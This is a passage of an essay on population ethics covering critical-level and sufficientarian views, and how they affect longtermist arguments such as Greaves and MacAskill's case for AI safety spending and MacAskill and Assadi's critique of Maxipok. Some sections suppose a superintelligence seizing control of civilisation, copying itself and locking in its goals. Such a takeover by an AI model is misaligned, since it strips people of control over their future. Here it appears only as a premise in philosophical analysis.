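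But the same margin applies in the other direction. Leaving *L* aside, survival is better only if *w* is at least 2α, so every future with an average between 0 and 2α is unranked against extinction. With α = 4, that includes a future of 10¹⁶ people at 6, which is a great improvement on extinction under critical-level utilitarianism. Lowering α and β to 0.1 would shrink the unranked range to between 0 and 0.2. A large enough population at 0.3 would then be better than any population of excellent lives, which is very close to the conclusion the view was supposed to avoid.

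Non-comparability also affects pairs of futures that seem easy to rank. With a critical level of 0, a future with 10¹⁶ people at 6 is far better than one with 10¹⁵ people at −1. With a critical level of 8, the first future is worse, because its value is −2 × 10¹⁶ and the second's is −9 × 10¹⁵. With a band from 0 to 8, the first future is therefore not better than the second, even though its lives are decent and every life in the second is worse than nothing. This is much harder to accept than doubt about whether survival at 6 is better than extinction.

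The paper's condition for avoiding the repugnant conclusion, in Theorem 5, contains a mistake. According to the theorem, a threshold view avoids that conclusion exactly when α is positive, or when α is zero or negative and *h*(*k*) is greater than −α*k* for every *k*. If α is zero and the threshold is a positive constant δ, this condition holds, since δ is greater than zero. But *m* people at a tiny positive welfare ε are better than *n* people at an excellent level ξ as soon as

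$$m\varepsilon-n\xi>\delta,$$

and a large enough *m* always achieves this. The repugnant conclusion follows.

The last step of the proof is wrong because it requires *h*(*k*)/*k* to exceed −α by at least a fixed positive amount for every *k*, whereas the stated condition allows the gap to shrink towards zero. The condition should be that the limit ℓ is greater than −α, which also covers positive critical levels. Corollary 2, which combines the paper's conditions, needs the same change. Bossert and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction. The mistake doesn't affect Theorem 6 or the results for α = 4, but it means that a constant threshold cannot let total utilitarianism avoid the repugnant conclusion.

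### Uncertain outcomes

The rules so far rank outcomes but not gambles between them. Blackorby and colleagues assume certainty, though they say in a footnote that their principles can be extended to uncertainty. Arrhenius and Stefánsson observe in *Population ethics under risk* (2025) that the field has paid less attention to uncertain prospects, even though most policy choices that affect population size involve them. Any effort to reduce extinction risk is such a gamble.

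The natural way to extend a critical band to uncertain outcomes is to calculate each option's expected critical-level value at every level in the band. One option is at least as good as another only if its expected value is at least as high at all of them. Which of Thornley's two donations is better depends on whether the critical level is below or above 1. A band from 0 to 8 includes levels on both sides of 1, so the donations are unranked, even though the expected average in his example is 10, which is high enough to make survival definitely better than extinction.

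Low probabilities don't remove the problem. Suppose 10¹⁶ people would live at a wellbeing level of 6 if humanity survived, and a project raises the chance of survival by one in a million. Ignoring the tiny contribution from *L*, the project is worth 6 × 10¹⁰ on a critical level of 0 and −2 × 10¹⁰ on a critical level of 8. A rival project that is certain to benefit people already alive is better only if it gives them more than 6 × 10¹⁰ units in total, or 7.5 for each of eight billion people. If it gives them less, the two projects are unranked.

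Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, derive this extension from more basic assumptions. They start with a set of ways of valuing outcomes, and count one gamble as at least as good as another exactly when its expected value is at least as high on each of them. They also assume some standard conditions, and that any two outcomes containing the same people are comparable. Their main further assumption, Personal Good, covers pairs of gambles that give each possible person the same chance of existing in both. If everyone who might exist has the same prospects in both gambles, the gambles are equally good. If some people have better prospects in one gamble and nobody has worse, that gamble is better.

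Together these assumptions allow only the expected critical-level rule with a set of critical levels, including versions that give extra weight to the worse off. They also imply that copying both populations the same number of times never changes how they rank, which excludes constant thresholds. Suppose α is 4 and the threshold is a constant 10. Adding one person at wellbeing level 10 gains only 6, so the outcomes are unranked. If we duplicate both populations, the gain is 12 and the larger population is better. Proportional thresholds avoid this change in ranking because the threshold doubles along with the gain.

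Lederman and colleagues then add one more principle, and the incompleteness disappears. Negative Dominance holds that one gamble cannot be better than another if none of its possible outcomes is at least as good as any possible outcome of the other. Their proof uses three possible people, Ann, Ben and Cat (the names are added here), and works for any band. Take the band from 0 to 8:

- **Gamble P** gives an equal chance of all three existing, with Ann at 4 and the others at 4.1, or of Ann existing alone at 4.
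- **Gamble Q** gives an equal chance of Ann and Ben existing, or of Ann and Cat existing, with everyone at 4.

Ann is certain to exist in both gambles, and Ben and Cat each have a one-half chance. Ben and Cat would be slightly better off under P, so Personal Good implies that P is better. But every outcome of Q contains two people at 4, and the band leaves this unranked against both of P's outcomes, three people at about 4 or one person at 4. Negative Dominance therefore implies that P is not better. The same conflict arises for any band with more than one level, so anyone who accepts all the assumptions must choose a single critical level.

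They find Negative Dominance plausible because it is hard to explain how one gamble could be better than another if none of its possible outcomes is at least as good as any of the other's. In this case, though, the explanation is that the chance of an extra person in P offsets the chance of a missing one, leaving a small gain for Ben and Cat. Someone who already accepts critical bands can reasonably reject Negative Dominance for this reason. Lederman and colleagues list other responses, such as rejecting Personal Good for egalitarian reasons, or denying that we can learn how to rank outcomes from how we rank gambles. But a defender of incomplete rankings must give up at least one principle that looks attractive on its own.

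### Absolute priority for people who have too little

Bossert has also worked on complete rankings that use a very different kind of threshold. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, study views on which people below a sufficiency threshold θ have absolute priority over everyone else. Critical-level sufficientarianism is the version whose critical level equals θ. It first compares populations by

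$$\sum_{u_i<\theta}\,[g(u_i)-g(\theta)],$$

where *g* is a continuous, increasing function that gives more weight to gains for the worse off among people below θ. The population with the higher sum is better, however well or badly everyone else fares. Only if the sums are equal does the view compare the corresponding sums for people at or above θ.

Every term in the first sum is negative, so adding anyone below θ makes a population worse, and no number of people above θ can compensate. Suppose everyone now alive would be above θ if humanity went extinct. Then a single future person below θ would make survival worse than extinction, even if 10¹⁶ others had wonderful lives.

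Extinction usually cuts lives short, though, and may push some people below θ. If it increases the shortfall, as measured by *g*, by 5 for each of eight billion people, the total increase is 4 × 10¹⁰. If each badly off future person has a shortfall of 1, survival is still worse once there are more than 4 × 10¹⁰ such people. That is only four in every million people if the future population is 10¹⁶.

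The 2021 paper's more general view allows the critical level to be above θ, but not below it. If adding someone slightly below θ could be an improvement, absolute priority would make it better for that person to be below θ than above it. This contradicts the principle that a gain for one person with no loss to anyone is an improvement. The general view can avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions when θ is zero and the critical level is positive. It is complete, but it escapes the 2005 impossibility theorem in the same way as Sakamoto's ranking. When θ is zero, absolute priority goes to people whose lives are not worth living, which seems easier to defend than giving it to everyone below some higher standard, but the arithmetic for extinction is the same.

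Uncertainty makes survival still harder to justify. If we extend the view to gambles by comparing expected shortfalls first, a 1% chance that 10¹³ future people (a thousandth of the future population) each have a shortfall of 1 adds 10¹¹ to survival's expected shortfall, which is more than the 4 × 10¹⁰ that extinction would add.

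## How do Greaves, MacAskill and others fit these views into the case for longtermism and for reducing AI risk?

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give the standard defence of strong longtermism, the view that in many important decisions the best options are those with the best effects on the far future. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), they first assume total utilitarianism and then ask how much of the argument holds without it. The figures below come from that paper, not from the essay of the same title in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad.

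Greaves and MacAskill start with the expected number of future beings, including any conscious digital minds. Their lowest estimate is 10¹⁴, which assumes ten billion lives per century for a million years. A one-in-a-billion chance that humanity fills the solar system gives 10¹⁸. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, and they think any reasonable figure is at least that high, because even a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way contributes 10³².

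They then compare two ways to spend $100. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Each $100 then lowers the risk by one in a trillion.

| Expected future beings | Lives saved per $100 of AI safety work | Compared with bednets | Smallest *w* − α at which AI safety still wins, if α = 4 |
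|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 4 × 10¹³ times | 10⁻¹³ |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 4 × 10⁷ times | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10¹⁴ | 100 | 4,000 times | 0.001 |

The last column adds a critical level to their figures, assuming that the catastrophe is extinction and that saving someone with a bednet gains as much welfare as an average future life contains. Bednets keep their full value because the person already exists, while each future life counts for *w* − α instead of *w*. On the lowest estimate, bednets do more good than AI safety only if (*w* − α)/*w* is below 1/4,000, which means the critical level must be within 0.025% of average future welfare or above it. If α = 4, AI safety does more good at any average above about 4.001. At an average of 3.999, $100 spent on AI safety does about as much harm as $100 spent on bednets does good.

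So the exact critical level hardly matters, but whether *w* is above or below it matters enormously. The relevant *w* is again that of the largest futures, in which people or digital minds fill the solar system or the galaxy, and we know much less about life in those futures than about life on Earth.

The value of α matters more when the advantage over bednets is smaller. On the estimate of 10¹⁸ future lives, Greaves and MacAskill calculate that $100 spent detecting large asteroids saves 0.3 lives, only 12 times as many as bednets. With α = 4, asteroid detection then does more good than bednets only if *w* is above about 4.36. On the estimate of 10¹⁴, it does less good than bednets even under total utilitarianism.

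The AI figures are rough and now old. Greaves and MacAskill had no hard evidence for the effect of spending. They cautiously assumed a 0.1% risk, when expert estimates tended to fall between 1% and 10%. At the time, the only major foundation focused on the problem spent under $30 million a year on it. AI has since advanced a great deal, and many more people work on making it safe. A higher risk would raise the return on spending, but a more crowded field would probably lower it. Even if the return fell by a factor of 100, AI safety would still beat bednets 40 times over on the lowest population estimate, though an α within 2.5% of *w* would then be enough to reverse the comparison.

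### Improving a future that will exist anyway

Greaves and MacAskill concede that the case for preventing extinction may depend on controversial views in population ethics. They try to avoid relying on these views in their second argument. If an artificial superintelligence took control of civilisation, or helped a dictator entrench himself, it could copy itself and keep its goals for as long as civilisation lasted. It might also settle other star systems, because more resources help with almost any goal. The future population would then be very large with or without such a takeover, and work on AI safety and policy would mainly affect how well its members lived.

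If *N* people will exist in both futures, and safety work raises their average welfare from *w*₁ to *w*₂, the critical-level value of the improvement is

$$N(w_2-\alpha)-N(w_1-\alpha)=N(w_2-w_1).$$

The critical level cancels, as it did for people already alive. Someone who thinks that future lives will fall below α, and that extinction would therefore be an improvement, still has a strong reason to make those lives better. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) use the same argument in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* to persuade people with person-affecting views, who care about improving people's lives but not about creating more people with good lives.

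In their chapter, they describe a catastrophic AI outcome as one that leaves humanity's future nearly worthless. They estimate that a £10,000 donation could do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, whereas giving it to the best short-term charities would save about four. How a positive α affects this estimate depends on why the future is nearly worthless. If nobody is left, preventing the catastrophe is worth *N*(*w* − α). If *N* beings remain with welfare close to zero, preventing it is worth the full *Nw*, because on a critical-level view their existence is far worse than extinction.

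The second argument therefore depends on whether the AIs that take over have welfare. Greaves and MacAskill think such a future might contain almost no humans, and argue that digital beings could have moral status. But if the AIs have no experiences and few humans survive, the takeover has nearly the same value as extinction in this calculation, and population ethics matters again.

### When the two futures differ in size

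The population also has to be roughly the same size in both futures. Suppose a superintelligence would create 2 × 10¹⁶ beings at welfare 5, while a future under human control would contain 10¹⁶ at welfare 9. Total utilitarianism favours the larger population, because its total welfare is 10¹⁷ rather than 9 × 10¹⁶, but critical-level utilitarianism favours the smaller one if the critical level is above 1.

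With a critical band, small differences in size can leave the futures unranked. Greaves and MacAskill set this problem aside in note 20 of their paper, citing the 1996 paper in which Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson introduced bands. They first reject theories on which outcomes are never comparable if they contain different people, or different numbers of people, and then say they leave out critical ranges "for similar reasons".

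But the reasons aren't very similar. A band does compare many populations of different sizes, so it doesn't have the feature that makes the other theories implausible. It can still cause trouble for their argument. Take a band from 0 to 10, and suppose that safety work raises average welfare from 5 to 5.1 while changing the population by a proportion *r*. At a critical level *c*, the gain per original person is

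$$(1+r)(5.1-c)-(5-c)=0.1+r(5.1-c).$$

If the population grows by more than about 2.04%, this is negative at *c* = 10 but positive at *c* = 0. If it shrinks by more than about 1.96%, the signs are reversed. In both cases the two futures are unranked, even though everybody in the better future could be slightly better off than anybody in the worse one.

A tolerance of 2% is very small here. Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios for the future range from 10¹⁴ to 10⁴⁵ lives, and we have little reason to expect a superintelligence and a human government to choose almost identical population sizes.

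Larger improvements are much more robust to differences in population size. With the same band, raising average welfare from 1 to 9 is better as long as neither population is more than nine times the size of the other. If one future's average is below the band and the other's is above it, such as −1 and 11, the second future is better whatever their sizes. The second argument therefore supports preventing terrible AI futures, but a critical band seriously weakens it as an argument for making a decent future slightly better.

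A constant ranking threshold does not create this problem at such a scale. With α = 4 and 10¹⁶ people, raising welfare from 5 to 5.1 adds 10¹⁵. A 2% change in population adds or subtracts 2.2 × 10¹⁴, so the total is still far above the earlier threshold of 10¹². If the population shrank by more than about 9%, the loss of people above α would outweigh the gain, but the view would still rank the two futures except very close to that point.

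### Acting without knowing which view is right

Many people are unsure whether there is a positive critical level. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, apply expected value to this uncertainty. They multiply the value each theory gives an option by one's credence in that theory, then add the results. This seems better to them than following the most likely theory, which could lead someone considering many theories to pick an option they are 90% sure is much worse.

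One difficulty is that the theories must share a scale. Greaves and Ord compare four people at welfare 50 with sixteen people at welfare 25. Total welfare rises from 200 to 400 and average welfare falls from 50 to 25, so if we split our credence equally and use the raw numbers, the larger population comes out better. But we could multiply all the average view's values by a million without changing how it ranks populations, and then the smaller population would come out better. Some pairs of theories have a natural common scale. Total utilitarianism and the view that only people already alive matter agree about benefits to those people, so we can give a unit of their welfare the same value in both theories.

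When the future population is large, total utilitarianism can then determine our choice even if we think it is probably false. Suppose a policy would give each of eight billion people one extra unit of welfare but raise the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If only existing people matter, the policy is worth about 8 × 10⁹. Under total utilitarianism, with 10¹⁶ future people at welfare 10, the expected loss is 10¹⁴. Weighted by a 1% credence in total utilitarianism, that loss is still 10¹², which is more than enough to reject the policy.

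The stakes grow as quickly with the size of the future on critical-level views as on total utilitarianism, so total utilitarianism does not dominate them in this way. The views also agree about benefits to existing people, so combining them produces another critical-level view, whose level is the credence-weighted average of their levels. With a 75% credence in total utilitarianism and 25% in a critical level of 4, the effective level is 1. If future people will live at 3, someone who thinks α is either 0 or 4 should favour survival only if their credence in total utilitarianism is above 25%. A small credence in a very high critical level can also have a large effect. For example, a 5% credence in a level of 100 raises the effective level by 5.

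MacAskill applies this reasoning in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He leans towards accepting the repugnant conclusion, but he also gives some weight to critical-level views, so he thinks we "end up with a low but positive critical level". On that view, survival is good unless future lives are barely worth living. This is a reasonable compromise for someone unsure about α, but the method behind it lets unlikely theories with enormous stakes outweigh likely ones. Greaves and Ord say they have some sympathy with readers who would take their result as a reason to reject the method.

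Greaves and Ord leave out incomplete rankings, so their result does not cover bands or ranking thresholds. One could include a band by averaging each of its levels with zero, the critical level in total utilitarianism. With equal credence in total utilitarianism and a band from 0 to 8, the effective band runs from 0 to 4, and a future at level 6 becomes better than extinction. But someone who thinks that unranked populations have no common scale of value could reject this averaging.

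### The joint statement on the repugnant conclusion

Sakamoto cites *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), a joint statement by 29 researchers, against making the repugnant conclusion the field's main concern. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. They also agree that the fact that it follows from many plausible principles is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive.

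The signatories include Greaves, MacAskill, Ord, Tarsney, Gustafsson, Stefánsson, Tännsjö and Broome. Susumu Cato, Bossert's co-author, also signed, but Bossert did not. The statement takes no position on whether the repugnant conclusion is true or whether avoiding it is desirable, so a signatory can still defend a positive critical level.

The paper even mentions a different argument for a critical-level view. Someone might find it plausible to ignore unaffected people, but implausible that adding any life worth living is harmless in the cases policymakers actually face. Those two judgements support a critical-level view without appealing to vast imaginary populations. The signatories disagree about the reasons for their shared conclusions, so only some of them need accept this argument. It still gives defenders of Bossert's principles a case for a positive α, even if the repugnant conclusion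 turns out to be acceptable.

### How averaging produces a critical level

Averaging works almost like a critical-level view when a large background population exists whatever we choose, as in the earlier case of wild animals. Tarsney and Thomas prove this and extend the result to views on which additional lives have diminishing value.

They illustrate the effect with a current generation of 10¹⁰ people, whose welfare a policy could raise from 1 to 1.5. Humanity has a 50% chance of surviving, in which case 10¹⁷ more people will live at 2. They calculate how large an increase in the chance of survival would be worth giving up the policy for, if we maximise expected average welfare:

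| Background population, with average welfare 0 | Increase in the chance of survival |
|---|---|
| None | 25 percentage points |
| 10¹³ | about 0.0125 percentage points |
| 10²⁰ | about 0.0000025 percentage points |

The last figure is almost exactly what a critical-level view with α = 0 gives. The background of 10¹³ is a cautious count of past mammals, weighted by lifespan and number of cortical neurons. Tarsney and Thomas's unweighted estimate is about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals since the extinction of the dinosaurs, which brings the result within a tenth of the critical-level figure. The background of 10²⁰ assumes a thousand alien civilisations as large as our future one.

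The effective critical level depends on who makes up this background. Small wild animals would probably put it slightly below zero, but if most of the background belongs to advanced alien civilisations, the level could be almost anything. If the aliens' average welfare were 3, future people with a welfare of 2 would lower the overall average, and their survival would count as a loss. Bossert and his co-authors treat the critical level as an ethical choice, but for an average utilitarian it depends on facts about animals and aliens that nobody can measure, which is the Euclid problem on a much larger scale.

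An average utilitarian could count only beings who live in the part of the future that our actions can reach. Tarsney and Thomas reply that people at different times would then average over different populations, and could work against each other despite having the same values and information. The average would also still include perhaps 10¹³ wild mammals in the next century alone, and most of our choices hardly change their numbers or welfare.

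### Against making existential risk the sole priority

MacAskill has since argued that longtermists should not concentrate only on existential risk. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, criticise a principle of Nick Bostrom's called Maxipok, which tells altruists to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. If *P* is that probability and *K* is the expected value of the future when catastrophe is avoided, the gain from an action is

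$$(P_1-P_0)K_0+P_1(K_1-K_0),$$

where the subscripts 0 and 1 mean without and with the action. Maxipok looks only at the first term. The second covers improvements to a surviving future, which is what Thornley's imaginary donor could buy instead of a lower risk of extinction.

In their main example, a strong world government would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but permanently make the future 5% less valuable. Under maxipok, the government is the better choice, although it lowers the expected value of the future from 99% to 95% of its potential. A positive critical level strengthens the example. If the 5% loss is a fall in average welfare from 10 to 9.5, then with α = 4 the expected value per future person falls from 5.94 to 5.5, a loss of about 7%, compared with 4% under total utilitarianism.

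MacAskill and Assadi think Maxipok would make sense if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. One reason to expect this is that any decent civilisation might eventually discover what is valuable and pursue it. They reply that a dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid learning it. A second reason is that value might have an upper limit, which many good futures would approach. But they find a lower limit on badness implausible, and without one, a tiny chance of an astronomically bad future could make survival bad in expectation. A third reason is that the best uses of resources might be vastly better than all the likely alternatives. They are undecided about this, but even if it is true, different groups could divide up space and use only part of it well, which would produce a future of intermediate value.

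MacAskill and Assadi argue that events other than extinction could also have permanent effects. In their view, advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and groups that settle distant star systems might be able to defend them forever. They think such a lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. They therefore want altruists to work on any event where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, including decisions about the legal rights of digital beings and the allocation of resources in space.

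A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of their summary, *Against Maxipok*, objects that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been, and so would already count as existential catastrophes. Whether that is right depends partly on the critical level. Suppose the best achievable future has an average welfare of 10, and a lock-in lowers the average without changing the population. Under total utilitarianism, the future loses 90% of its value only if the average falls to 1. With a critical level of α = 4, it loses 90% if the average falls to 4.6. Many mediocre futures therefore count as existential catastrophes if the critical level is positive, and under Maxipok we should then prevent them too.
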